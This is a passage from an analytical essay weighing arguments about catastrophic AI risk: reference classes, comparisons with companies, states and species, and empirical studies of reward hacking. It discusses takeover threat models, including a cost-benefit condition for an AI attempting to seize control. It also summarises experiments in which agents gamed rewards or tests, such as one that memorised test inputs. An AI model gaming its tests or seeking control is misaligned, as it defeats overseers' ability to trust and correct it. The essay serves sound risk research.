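| Threatening inventions | Chance of human extinction per invention | 0.61% to 6.33% | 3.94% | With no extinctions to count, the prior matters a great deal |
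| Product defects | Share of products with a serious defect | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.29% | A fatal defect in a car is far less severe than extinction |
| Known extinction risks | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.00539% | AI that acts on goals may be more dangerous than an accident of nature |

The highest mean is more than a thousand times the lowest, partly because the rows measure different things. The product figures include cars under recall, and most recalled cars never hurt anyone. Freitas-Groff adds that recalls partly reflect how much a society cares about safety, so a safer country may record more defects. He also got a mean of 0.0718% for AI systems to date, using a database of AI incidents. But none of the curves he fitted to the deaths passed a statistical test, and he considers the result uninformative about extinction.

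He gives newly capable species the most weight, followed by known extinction risks. The estimate for species depends heavily on how the class is defined. People may have wiped out about half of all large mammal species, which gives 50% if humans are the only members of the class. But there are eight species of great ape, and as far as he knows the other seven have not caused extinctions of this kind. Dividing by eight gives 6.25%, and dividing by the 450 or so species of primate gives 0.11%. Readers who think human intelligence is special will prefer 50%, while those who think chimpanzees are also a fair example of a newly capable species will prefer a lower figure.

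Even the method of averaging changes the estimate. Across all of Freitas-Groff's classes, the ordinary weighted mean is 3.75%, while the geometric mean, which gives small values more influence, is 0.032%. He presents the work as a rough, non-academic starting point and advises people to adjust it. He also estimates the share of humanity's resources that AI might control, a broader measure than extinction, with means of about 16% to 26%. A low chance of extinction therefore doesn't imply that people would keep control.

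His figures for inventions follow directly from the formula for the Jeffreys prior. Nobody has observed an invention causing human extinction, so the only input from history is $n$, the number of inventions that might have seemed threatening at the time. His lowest and highest estimates correspond to these counts:

$$\frac{0.5}{81+1} \approx 0.61\% \qquad\qquad \frac{0.5}{7+1} \approx 6.3\%$$

He got about 81 by picking out every invention on a historical timeline for which he could construct a story of extinction-like catastrophe. Grouping those inventions into distinct categories leaves about nine and gives an estimate of 5.0%. He got about seven by working out what share of today's emerging technologies people plausibly consider an extinction risk and applying that share to the past. All three calculations use the same history, which contains no extinctions, so the tenfold difference comes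 entirely from how he counts.

A uniform prior over $\theta$ would instead give a mean of $1/(n+2)$, which nearly doubles both ends of the range, to 1.2% and 11%. Freitas-Groff thinks the invention figures should perhaps be treated as an upper bound, since they leave out everything else we know, such as how long humanity has already lasted.

Freitas-Groff argues that comparing reference classes is useful even if each side favours the class that suits it, a problem forecasters call reference class tennis. The argument is that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the comparison shows which class someone has to rely on to reach a high or low number. This is a fair defence, and it makes the choice of class the main question. Philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing.

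### Rules for choosing a class

Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. An insurer assessing a fifty-year-old smoker should use the death rate of fifty-year-old smokers rather than that of all fifty-year-olds, provided it has records of enough smokers. The rule works well when the classes are nested but fails when they only overlap.

*Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (Chang, Diana and Tolbert 2024) describes a legal case in which the possible reference classes overlapped but none contained another. Officers arrested Charles Shonubi at John F. Kennedy Airport in New York with 103 balloons of heroin in his digestive tract. For sentencing, the court needed an estimate of how much he had smuggled over eight suspected trips. A government statistician used data on Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. He could also have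 used data on smugglers caught there who lived in New Jersey, like Shonubi, or even on toll booth operators, since Shonubi was one.

The narrowest reference class for AI is superhuman optimisers, which is empty. Wider classes include newly capable species, inventions, products and goal-directed organisations, and none is just a narrower version of the others. Reichenbach's rule would let us discard "all human actors" if we had good statistics on a smaller class that included the AI system, but we don't.

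Daniel Steel looks for a shared causal mechanism instead. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), he discusses aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes liver cancer in rats but has much less effect on mice. Both animals convert it into a dangerous compound, but mice are much better at neutralising that compound. Human livers resemble rat livers in this respect, so rats are the better guide to the danger for people. In Steel's method, which he calls comparative process tracing, researchers work out the mechanism in the animal, then compare it with the human one at the stages where an important difference is most likely.

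Extrapolating from rats to humans requires some knowledge of the human mechanism, but a researcher who already knew the whole mechanism would not need the rats. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, describes the underlying problem as determining when causal claims can transfer between populations that differ in ways that affect the cause. *Models and mechanisms*, a paper on animal research that also proposes comparative process tracing, says that any account of extrapolation must work despite relevant differences and with limited information about the target. Steel's solution is to check only the stages of the mechanism that are likely to differ.

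On Steel's approach, someone who cites the human record should first say what kept the damage small. In the dam case, it was a lawsuit that the company could not ignore. An AI system is likely to differ in whether people would notice the damage and whether anything would make the system stop. If some feature of AI blocked every route from complaint to correction, even a perfect record of correcting companies would be no guide to the risk from AI. Steel's rule at least identifies what to investigate, although there is little evidence on either question for superhuman systems.

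John Norton argues in *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003) that facts about the subject matter, rather than any general rule, justify an induction. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, we can safely infer that all bismuth does. An inference of the same form about wax, based on a few samples that melt at 91°C, would be a bad one. The difference is that bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share their melting point, while "wax" covers many different mixtures.

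The track-record argument would need a comparable fact about actors that pursue goals. The damage such actors cause varies too much to provide one, much as the melting point of wax varies between samples. Humans, for example, hunted the moa to extinction. There is more support for the narrower generalisation that damage tends to stay limited when the people who suffer it have power over whoever causes it. This supports an inference only about AI systems that people can reliably stop.

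The blog post *But AI is Different* objects to all such distinctions. It argues that believers in AI risk can dismiss any precedent by imagining a system powerful enough to make the comparison fail, so no evidence could count against them. A commenter that describes itself as an AI agent replies that forcing an unprecedented system into a reference class is just as arbitrary as exempting it from one. The post's objection is justified when someone merely asserts that AI is different, but it has less force against someone who names a difference that others can check, such as whether a court could make a particular system stop.

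### Why statistics and definitions don't remove the problem

With enough cases, data can help us choose between reference classes. Chang and colleagues cite research on three well-tested scores for the risk of heart disease, which doctors can use to decide whether a patient should take aspirin. For at least 60% of the patients who might receive it, the advice depended on which score the doctor used. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, show how to narrow such disagreements. Researchers can track what happens to the patients for whom two models give clearly different predictions. At least one model must be wrong about that group on average, so its owner can correct it, and repeating the process brings the models' predictions closer together. Roth and Tolbert say explicitly that this does not solve the problem for an individual case, and the first superhuman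 AI would be an individual case.

Redefining probability doesn't help much either, because the problem isn't confined to frequencies, as Hájek shows. The classical theory divides the number of favourable outcomes by the number of equally possible ones, so anyone using it has to choose a set of outcomes. Someone who treats probability as a physical tendency to produce a result has to specify the set-up that has the tendency. Subjectivists, for whom probability is a person's degree of belief, can avoid the problem by allowing any consistent beliefs, but then they can't say why 1% is a better estimate than 50%.

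Hájek proposes taking conditional probability as basic. An AI system would then have a probability of causing catastrophe given that it is an invention, and another given that it is a newly capable agent, but no single probability apart from such conditions. He accepts that people must still decide which condition should guide their beliefs. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) reaches a similar position about medicine, where the hard part is identifying the objective considerations that should constrain a doctor's degree of belief about one patient.

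### Putting a number on the doubt

If the choice of class remains uncertain, an estimate of AI risk should include that uncertainty. Let $w$ be someone's credence (degree of belief) that the human record applies to AI. Let $p$ be the probability of catastrophe if it does apply, and $q$ the probability if it doesn't. Then the overall probability is

$$P = wp + (1-w)q$$

Suppose a fairly confident defender of the track-record argument sets $w$ at 0.9, $p$ at 0.1% and $q$ at 20%. The result is

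$$P = 0.9 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 2.09\%$$

Almost all of $P$ comes from the 10% chance that the record is irrelevant. Adding another million well-behaved companies could reduce $p$ almost to zero, but $P$ would still be 2%. With the same $q$, getting $P$ below 0.1% would require $w$ to be above 99.5%. Only evidence that AI resembles human actors in the relevant ways could justify a $w$ that high.

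*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) uses a formula of this form to treat expert arguments that some disaster is extremely unlikely. Here $w$ is the probability that the argument is sound. If an argument gives a risk of one in a billion, and one such argument in a thousand contains a serious mistake, then the chance of a mistake may add far more to the risk than the one in a billion does. The paper gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The bomb's designers assumed that one of the lithium isotopes in the fuel would hardly react. It did react, and the bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted.

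The value of $q$ is a guess. If the human record doesn't apply, it is hard to see where 20% comes from, and someone who wants a frightening answer can choose a high $q$. With $w$ at 0.9 and $p$ at 0.1%, a $q$ of 1% gives a total of 0.19%, while a $q$ of 50% gives 5.09%. Learning that the record is irrelevant removes one reason for thinking AI safe but doesn't show that AI is dangerous, so $q$ should be whatever a person would believe on the remaining evidence. Using the mean for newly capable species, 6.69%, would give a total of about 0.76%.

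Anyone who leaves $q$ out and reports $p$ as the overall risk is still assuming either that the record certainly applies or that the risk would be just as low if it didn't. The second assumption is also a guess about $q$, and a less visible one. The formula is most useful for finding where people disagree. *But AI is Different* remarks that well-informed people with the same facts arrive at risks as far apart as 1% and 50%. Two people who agree that $p$ is 0.1% and $q$ is 60% will end up about that far apart if one is 98.5% confident that the record applies and the other is 17% confident, so they should be arguing about $w$.

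A better objection is that relevance comes in degrees. Statisticians who run clinical trials sometimes include data from older trials but give it less weight, counting each old patient as, say, a hundredth of a new one. If each human case counts as a hundredth of an AI case, a thousand human cases count as ten AI cases, and a million count as ten thousand. A longer record would keep lowering the estimated risk, with no floor at 2%.

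The choice of model depends on whether the reasons for doubt differ between human cases. If some companies closely resemble AI systems and others hardly do, discounting makes sense, and evidence from more companies will help. But the usual reasons for doubt apply to every human actor. For example, no company has been far more capable than all of humanity, so evidence from a million companies reduces that doubt no more than evidence from a thousand. The formula with $w$ is the better model for such shared doubts.

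### A transfer that physicists earned

Physicists faced the same questions about particle colliders and found much better answers. Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva started up in 2008, some people feared it might create a microscopic black hole that would grow and swallow the Earth. Most physicists thought any such black hole would evaporate almost immediately, but for the safety case they also considered what would happen if it didn't.

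They began with a record. Cosmic rays are particles from space, mostly protons, and some hit the atmosphere with enormous energy. The LHC's design called for two beams of protons to meet head-on with a combined energy of 14 TeV (trillion electronvolts). A cosmic ray hits a proton that is nearly at rest, so to make an equally violent collision it needs an energy of

$$E \approx \frac{(14\ \text{TeV})^2}{2m_pc^2} \approx 10^{17}\ \text{electronvolts}$$

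where $m_pc^2$ is the energy contained in a proton's mass. Cosmic rays this energetic are rare but have been arriving for billions of years. Ellis and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that nature had already carried out about a hundred thousand LHC experimental programmes on Earth, and the planet is still here.

Critics pointed out that when a cosmic ray hits a proton at rest, whatever the collision produces keeps moving forward at close to the speed of light. A black hole made this way could pass through the Earth in about a twentieth of a second. At the LHC, the momentum of the two beams cancels out, so a black hole might emerge slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to capture it. The Earth's survival might therefore show only that *fast* black holes are harmless. Another billion years of cosmic rays would not have resolved this objection, just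 as adding more companies to the record doesn't resolve the doubts about AI.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, answered it by looking for objects that would stop even the fast black holes. A black hole with an electric charge would lose speed in ordinary matter, so the Earth would have caught some. A neutral one could pass through the Earth, but a white dwarf or neutron star would stop it. These are the remains of dead stars, so dense that a teaspoon of white dwarf weighs several tonnes, and cosmic rays hit them too. Giddings and Mangano calculated how fast a trapped black hole would grow under a wide range of assumptions. In every scenario where one could damage the Earth within the Sun's lifetime, such black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can see and know to be very old.

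The argument also avoids survivorship bias. If black holes had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to notice, but astronomers could notice if old white dwarfs were missing.

This transfer meets the rules that the track-record argument has difficulty meeting. Steel asks for a comparison at the stage where the mechanisms differ, and here they differed in the speed of the black hole. Norton asks for a fact that justifies the inference, and physicists have one, because collisions between the same particles at the same energy have the same possible products wherever they happen. The argument could still contain a mistake, which is why Ord and his co-authors discussed the LHC. But $w$ is high because critics named a specific difference and physicists found cases in which it did not matter.

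An equally good argument about AI would need past actors that had the disputed feature, such as being far more capable than everyone around them, and still had small side effects. The clearest example of actors with that feature is humans among other animals, and the side effects of human activity were not small.

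## What companies, states and other species show about more capable actors

Companies and states are the most capable actors people have lived with. A large company can design an airliner, which no individual could do in a lifetime, and a large state can fight a war on another continent. If side effects grow with an actor's capability, companies and states should already show this pattern.

### The argument from companies

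In a 2022 essay for AI Impacts, Katja Grace sets out the standard argument for existential risk from AI in three premises, then rewrites each with companies in place of AI. She objects that the argument "proves too much about corporations", because the same reasoning would show that companies are about to destroy humanity, which hardly anyone believes.

The first premise is that superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed. People will pay for systems that pursue goals, training may produce such systems by accident, and a system with inconsistent goals is under some pressure to make them consistent. Most of this also applies to companies. Investors pay for companies that pursue profit, and a company whose departments work against each other loses money until someone stops them. Companies have no obvious counterpart to training, but Grace doesn't think the argument depends on the parts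 that don't apply.

The second premise is that the outcomes these systems aim at will be about as bad for people as an empty universe. It is hard to find a goal that is useful and also harmless when pursued without limit, and hard to give a system exactly the goal its designers intended. Companies have both problems. The goal "maximise revenue" leaves out almost everything people value, and a founder who writes "serve the public" into the charter can't make later managers want to do it.

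The third premise is that systems with bad goals will take control of the future, either suddenly or by accumulating power over many years. Companies outperform individuals at many intellectual tasks, and they accumulate money and political influence. Yet other people and organisations can keep the problems companies cause under control, "for some definition of 'under control'", as Grace puts it.

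Some people accept the comparison and become more worried about companies. *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?* notes that people who think of companies as misaligned superintelligences tend to divide along political lines, and that some of them want companies much more tightly controlled or even abolished. But someone can want stricter rules for retailers without expecting a retailer to wipe out humanity, and Grace's objection requires only that people not expect that.

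One response is that companies differ from AI because they consist of people, who can rein them in, and because they may not be clever or coherent enough to take over. Grace accepts that such differences could matter, but says anyone who relies on one should write it into the original argument, so that the premises are true of AI and false of companies. This is fair, because readers can't check an unstated premise.

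### Owners, customers and agents

The economist Robin Hanson takes a similar view in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023). Most AI systems come from large organisations, which he calls already "superintelligent" because they can do intellectual work far beyond any individual's ability. Law and competition push these organisations to supply AI that behaves well. If a system misbehaves, its makers and customers usually suffer most of the harm, so they have good reason to test it. Hanson expects the worst failures to resemble military coups or managers stealing from shareholders, which are bad but seldom threaten the rest of the world. Where a failure could hurt outsiders more than the organisation responsible, he would extend liability law and perhaps require insurance.

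Hanson says that companies sometimes hurt everyone a little, for example through pollution, but that such cases are rare. Leaded petrol and carbon dioxide are hard to reconcile with this claim. Drivers who bought leaded petrol got the smooth engine they paid for, but the children who breathed the fumes had no part in the sale. A company's incentive to test its products is strongest for harms that its customers notice. AI Impacts similarly argues that buyers will avoid AI systems whose side effects make them not worth having, but will probably still choose more single-minded systems than would be best for society, because other people bear some of the harm.

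Hanson makes a more general argument in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reply to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano fears that AI systems will pursue easily measured targets, such as profit or a low number of complaints to the police, so effectively that people gradually lose control of society. Hanson treats this as a case of the principal-agent problem, which economists have studied for decades. An agent works for someone else, the principal, and can earn extra income, called agency rents, when the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does.

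Hanson thinks it plausible that these losses grow roughly in proportion to the work. If an AI system does work worth $V$ and its owner loses a share $s$ of that value, the owner keeps

$$(1-s)V$$

Suppose $s$ stays at 20% while $V$ rises from 100 to 1,000. The owner's gain rises from 80 to 800, although the loss also grows tenfold. The owner would end up worse off than before only if $s$ rose above 92%. Hanson knows of nothing in the literature on agency that would lead us to expect such a rise. Economists usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, yet their models produce only modest losses.

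However, those models usually assume that the principal is also perfectly rational and that the agent can't break the contract, so they are little help in judging what happens when the principal is much less capable than the agent. Hanson himself lists hidden information and easy coordination among agents as things that make agency harder, and many copies of one AI system might have both. The formula also leaves out everyone except the owner, so a dam company could serve its client perfectly, with $s$ at zero, and still destroy the fishery.

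*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* says the usefulness of these models depends on whether they capture the relevant features of AI risk. Hanson's example of a rich or royal twelve-year-old who needs advisers is closer to the disputed feature. He doubts that the child would do worse with cleverer advisers. A comment under the forum post *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* suggests comparing how often advisers deposed child and adult monarchs. If they deposed children no more often, this would be some evidence that a wide gap in wisdom doesn't make delegation more dangerous. Edward V of England, whose case fits badly with Hanson's optimism, was twelve in 1483 when his uncle and official Protector took the throne as Richard III. But one case doesn't show how often advisers deposed child monarchs, and even a complete count would cover only the gap between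 a child and a capable adult.

### How far a company exceeds a person

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence: minds that are faster than human ones, groups that achieve more by working together, and minds that think better. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* concludes that companies come closest to the second kind, collective superintelligence, but Bostrom reserves that term for systems much more powerful than existing human groups.

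In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played one game against more than 50,000 people, who voted online on each move with advice from several strong young players. Kasparov won after four months and called the game one of the hardest he had played. The crowd played far better than most of its members could have alone, but adding ten thousand more voters would probably not have produced a better move than its best analysts could find.

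Defenders of the standard argument usually answer Grace by pointing to this limit. Walmart, the largest private employer, has about two million workers, or roughly one in 4,000 of the world's people. Those workers have their own goals, and Walmart spends heavily on getting them to cooperate. A company therefore has no clear way to become more powerful than the rest of humanity. An AI system might, because its owners could run more copies on more computers, and the copies might share one goal and coordinate more easily than employees do.

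The post *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* expects a much larger gap, in which people will probably have to control something more intelligent than a hundred copies of the mathematician John von Neumann thinking a hundred times faster than he did. If so, we can learn very little about managing AI from the difficulty of managing a company. But the figure is an assumption, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* considers "superintelligence" incoherent in its usual sense. It expects people and organisations to keep most of the control in a world with advanced AI.

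This reply meets Grace's demand but narrows the argument. The third premise can now read, "If AI systems with bad goals become more capable than the rest of humanity together, and coordinate well, they will take control." Companies don't satisfy that condition, so the argument no longer applies to them. But it also no longer covers systems only somewhat more capable than the best human, which is what Grace's essay means by superhuman AI. To reach its conclusion, the argument needs a further premise that people will keep building more capable systems until some of them meet the condition.

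The track-record argument has a similar weakness, because adding more companies to the record doesn't close the gap in capability between companies and superhuman AI. How much intellectual work AI systems will do, and how much of it will serve goals people didn't intend, are empirical questions, as AI Impacts points out. AI systems that together could do slightly more intellectual work than one von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems that could do as much as a million civilisations probably could.

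### States as the harder case

Companies aren't the most powerful human organisations, and one reason is that states don't let them be. No government would allow a company to keep nuclear missiles. Companies' good record is therefore partly due to states restraining them. States are a better test of what an actor does with no authority above it.

By the usual estimates, states held about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986. Each state built its arsenal for protection from its rivals, and the danger to civilisation was a side effect. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, by some accounts, the captain of a Soviet submarine wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships until another officer on board, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Nobody can say how likely a nuclear war was, but no company has ever come as close to ending civilisation as these states did.

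Some states have also done enormous damage by pursuing ordinary proxy objectives. In 1958 the Chinese government set out to raise grain and steel production very quickly. Local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests, and the state took grain from the villages based on those reports. Most estimates of deaths from the resulting famine range from 15 to 45 million. In the same period, a national campaign killed sparrows because they ate grain. Sparrows also eat insects, which multiplied, and in 1960 the government took sparrows off its list of pests. China eventually recovered, so in one sense people corrected the harm, but only after a disaster larger than any a company has caused by itself.

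More power allows both larger mistakes and larger corrections. The United States was far richer and better armed than China in 1958 but had no famine, so side effects don't simply grow with power. States have also made many of the largest repairs, including the treaty that saved the ozone layer. Whether corrections arrive depends a good deal on who can make a government change course.

States usually have to take other states into account. Rory Svarc argued that AI systems and people could, like nations, have conflicting goals without destroying each other. In a sympathetic reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that a state may seek power and still care at least a little about people elsewhere. But they point out that peace between states depends partly on deterrence, which requires rivals of roughly comparable power, and that people may be unable to deter a far more powerful AI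 system. They also think that, over thousands of years, states themselves pose a serious risk of catastrophes on the scale of extinction.

Deterrence is the kind of difference Grace asked for, because others can threaten companies and most states with serious losses. A rewritten premise could be that an actor with bad goals will take control if nobody else can threaten it in this way. The human record contains few actors that were free of such threats on a global scale. The nearest may be the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. It didn't use them to seize control of the world, which is mildly reassuring, but it had few bombs at first and an electorate tired of war.

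### Whether harder goals bring worse side effects

Another reason to expect more dangerous side effects is that people will want AI systems to do things nobody has managed to do. A system that reliably achieves such a goal must, almost by definition, find a method that people haven't found. Money, computing power and influence over people help with nearly everything, so many methods for achieving very hard goals will involve acquiring them. The designers may never have thought to rule those methods out.

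For example, delivering a parcel takes a van, and people know most of the ways vans do damage. Ending malaria means dealing with mosquitoes, governments, landowners and wetlands in dozens of countries. A system whose only objective was ending malaria would find it useful to control health budgets, and might drain every marsh it could reach. Human campaigners also raise money, lobby ministers and drain marshes, but they care about other things too. Competition can make goals even harder, because once one trading firm uses a very capable system, its rivals want one that can beat it.

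The argument's weak step is the inference from "unfamiliar" to "dangerous". Biologists had worked on predicting the shapes of proteins for fifty years when, in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold did it far more accurately than any earlier method. It didn't acquire money or influence to do this. It produced coordinates, and people decided how to use them. So the argument is more convincing for hard goals that a system must achieve by acting in the world and choosing most of the steps itself.

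In the AI Impacts essay, Grace gives three reasons to expect less from very capable systems, and each is relevant to their side effects. The first is that some tasks leave little headroom, meaning room to do better than people already do. Nobody can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, forks are already nearly as good as they can be, and chaos may prevent anyone from forecasting the weather more than a few weeks ahead. But competitive tasks and tasks that mostly take thinking time probably leave much more headroom, and Grace guesses that there is a lot overall.

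Limited room for improvement is less reassuring about side effects than about power, because the size of the gain doesn't limit the damage. Suppose engineers have already found a dam site that yields 99% of the electricity a river can supply. A better optimiser can gain only the last 1%, but if its objective includes only electricity, it will take that 1% even if that destroys every fishery on the river.

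Her second reason is that intelligence and power are only loosely connected. People with an IQ of 130 earn perhaps $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is useful but doesn't put them in charge. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann working on it. Grace infers that a single system somewhat cleverer than any person would not match what whole societies can do. This is a good reason to doubt that the first superhuman system could take over by itself. It is less reassuring about many systems working together, and Grace suspects that AI would coordinate better than people do.

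The third reason is cost. Controlling the world would help with almost any goal, Grace says, including finding romance, but nobody looking for a partner starts there, because it is absurdly expensive and difficult. An AI system trying to raise Amazon's market share might likewise find that murdering everyone is never its best plan. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt to seize control succeeds, $G$ the benefit to the actor's goal if it does, and $C$ the cost of trying, including the likely punishment. For an actor that weighs only these things, an attempt is worthwhile when

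$$pG > C$$

With invented values of 100 for $G$ and 10 for $C$, the attempt becomes worthwhile once $p$ exceeds 10%. An actor with a 0.1% or even a 9% chance of success will leave the government alone, but an actor with the same goal and an 11% chance will make the attempt. Grace is right that whether AI systems will cross such a threshold is a quantitative question. But observing a million companies with a negligible chance of success can't help answer it, because they would all behave the same way wherever the threshold was.

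### Humans and other species

The rival comparison is with what humans did to other animals. The gap in ability here may match the one between superhuman AI and humans, and it is at least large, since no moa could understand what the settlers were doing. The comparison also shows that indifference is enough to cause an extinction, because the people who cleared New Zealand's forests wanted food and farmland and had no hostility toward the moa they wiped out.

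A large gap in intelligence doesn't always let one species dominate another. AI Impacts notes that elephants are much cleverer than gnats but don't rule them. Grace thinks humans became powerful largely because they share discoveries and accumulate them over generations. A genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to fetch a pot of water, while an ordinary American today can order drinks from across the oceans. *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* similarly argues that humans displaced other species because those species couldn't share innovations well. Hanson adds that, since then, sharing has let most of the world gain from even the biggest innovations.

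This corrects the usual account of human success but doesn't make the comparison much more comforting. AI systems can read most of what people have written, so they start with much of human knowledge. Moa never benefited from human farming, but people could benefit from AI systems' discoveries, provided that the systems share them and people can still use them.

The comparison fails because people make AI themselves. They design the systems, train them and choose which ones to release, whereas moa had no control over what the settlers were like or which of them arrived. According to Quillette, developers will shape AI systems to fit jobs that people now do, and so to think and act roughly as people do. Such shaping has worked before. Over thousands of years people turned wolves into dogs, largely by keeping the animals that behaved well around them, and few dogs now threaten their owners.

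Dog breeders, however, were far more capable than their dogs and could see most of what the dogs did. History has no clear case of a species deliberately shaping something much more capable than itself. Selection also favours only what the selectors can observe. Breeders can get calm dogs by keeping the calmest puppies. When developers keep the AI systems that pass a test, experiments are needed to find out how far those systems also do what the developers wanted.

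### Experiments on stronger optimisation

Researchers have measured what happens when a system pursues a proxy objective harder or more skilfully. Most of these experiments concern reward hacking rather than side effects, but both problems begin with an objective that omits something people want.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied reward models, which learn from examples to predict which answers people will prefer. Developers train language models to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. Because human opinions are expensive to collect, the researchers replaced them with the scores of one large "gold" reward model. They trained smaller proxy models to imitate it, optimised a language model's answers to score well on a proxy, and tracked the gold score throughout.

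The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. In the simplest version, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the best. The gold score then follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from where they began, $\alpha$ is how much early optimisation helps, and $\beta$ is how quickly the proxy's errors catch up. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting value by $d = \alpha/\beta$. Training by reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$.

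More optimisation therefore helped up to a point and then did harm. The size of the language model mattered less than we might expect, because a larger one gained less from optimisation but didn't exploit the proxy noticeably more. Larger reward models helped considerably. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) overstates the result by describing this work as proof of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The proxy was a useful target for a while, and the gold model only imitated human judgement.

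Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt found a more worrying pattern in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They gave learning agents of varying capability faulty rewards in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, blood sugar control and a video game. More capable agents often scored higher on the faulty reward but produced worse real outcomes, and in some cases outcomes worsened suddenly as capability increased. In one simulation, agents controlled some of the cars where a side road joined a motorway, and were rewarded for high average speed instead of short journeys. Smaller networks merged the cars sensibly. Above a certain size, the networks learned to hold their own cars back so that traffic on the motorway could go fast. This raised the average speed but left people stuck on the side road, and tests of the smaller networks would have given little warning of it.

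More recent results partly contradict that pattern. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, asked AI agents to build 30 pieces of software, from a short program that reads data files to an entire operating system kernel. The agents could run tests that checked each feature separately. The researchers kept back other tests that used the same features in combination, as the written instructions required, and measured

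$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

the difference between the shares of visible and hidden tests that the software passed. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models tended to have smaller gaps, although even the strongest had some. The worst gaps grew with the size of the task. The level that only a tenth of runs exceeded rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the code, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent's 2,900-line "compiler" simply memorised the test inputs and looked up the answers.

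Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but a program can also fail the hidden tests because of ordinary programming mistakes. Stronger models make fewer of these, so their smaller gaps may partly reflect better programming rather than greater faithfulness to what the user wanted. Giving agents more attempts didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often became worse. This is closer to what Gao and his co-authors found, since extra attempts put more pressure on the same imperfect tests.

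These results suggest that greater ability and stronger optimisation can have opposite effects. A more capable model is better at working out what people meant, but optimising a fixed proxy more strongly makes the proxy's omissions matter more. People will probably also give more capable models longer and harder tasks, where the largest gaps appeared.

Improving the proxy helps in some experiments. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models hacked less. The hacking rate for a model with 32 billion parameters fell to 11.9% when it was trained on clean data with a better reward that took account of the correct answer. Neither model size nor reward design eliminated hacking, even together.

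A larger reward model is not always a better proxy. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight openly available reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit the model's weaknesses. On average, the models scored the good answer higher between 68% and 84% of the time. A model with 20 billion parameters did worse in most categories than some with 3 or 8 billion. This qualifies the 2022 finding that larger reward models resist exploitation better, although the eight models came from different developers and differ in more than size.

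All of this leaves open what the remaining failures look like. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

A model's error is bias if it gives the same wrong answer to a question every time, and mostly variance if it gives a different wrong answer each time. People who worry about AI takeover are most concerned about systems dominated by bias, which consistently pursue the wrong objective. Failures dominated by variance are more like industrial accidents. In the paper's artificial test environment, variance came to dominate as models grew.

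An artificial test can't establish that the same holds for far more capable systems. If it does, their failures would resemble those of companies more than the standard argument implies. A system that keeps changing its aim would have difficulty accumulating power over several years, but it could still do great damage in a single night, as a company did in 1984 when gas escaped from its pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people.

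## What happens to the things an objective leaves out

The manager of a dam company wants to deliver the electricity specified in the contract, but also wants to keep the company's licence, get home for dinner and not be remembered for flooding villages. The contract leaves out these other goals, but they still limit the damage, because someone with many goals will give up progress on one when it does too much harm to another.

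People also want most things less as they get more of them, so the tenth fish matters much less than the first. And they usually stop searching once they find something good enough, a habit that the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. A surveyor who has found an affordable dam site doesn't examine ten thousand others, and so never discovers the one that would cut the cost by another 1% by ruining the whole river.

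Builders also share most of their values with the people they affect. The company and the villages disagree about the fishery, but both want clean water and want their children to survive. Even a selfish builder protects much of what the villagers need, because the builder's own family needs it. The moa had no such protection, because the settlers wanted to use its forest for other purposes.

An actor that maximises a single incomplete objective has none of these restraints. AI Impacts gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes would satisfy both, but they become rivals once their projects need the same limited energy. An objective that is harmless in itself can therefore conflict with everything else that uses the same resources.

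### A theorem about omitted values

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this worry mathematically. In the model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world, such as electricity, fish and clean air, and their true utility $U$ rises whenever any attribute rises. A shared resource limit, $C(s) \le 0$ for world state $s$, stops all the attributes from rising indefinitely. Each attribute also has a minimum value. A robot maximizes a proxy utility that depends on only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$, within the resource limit.

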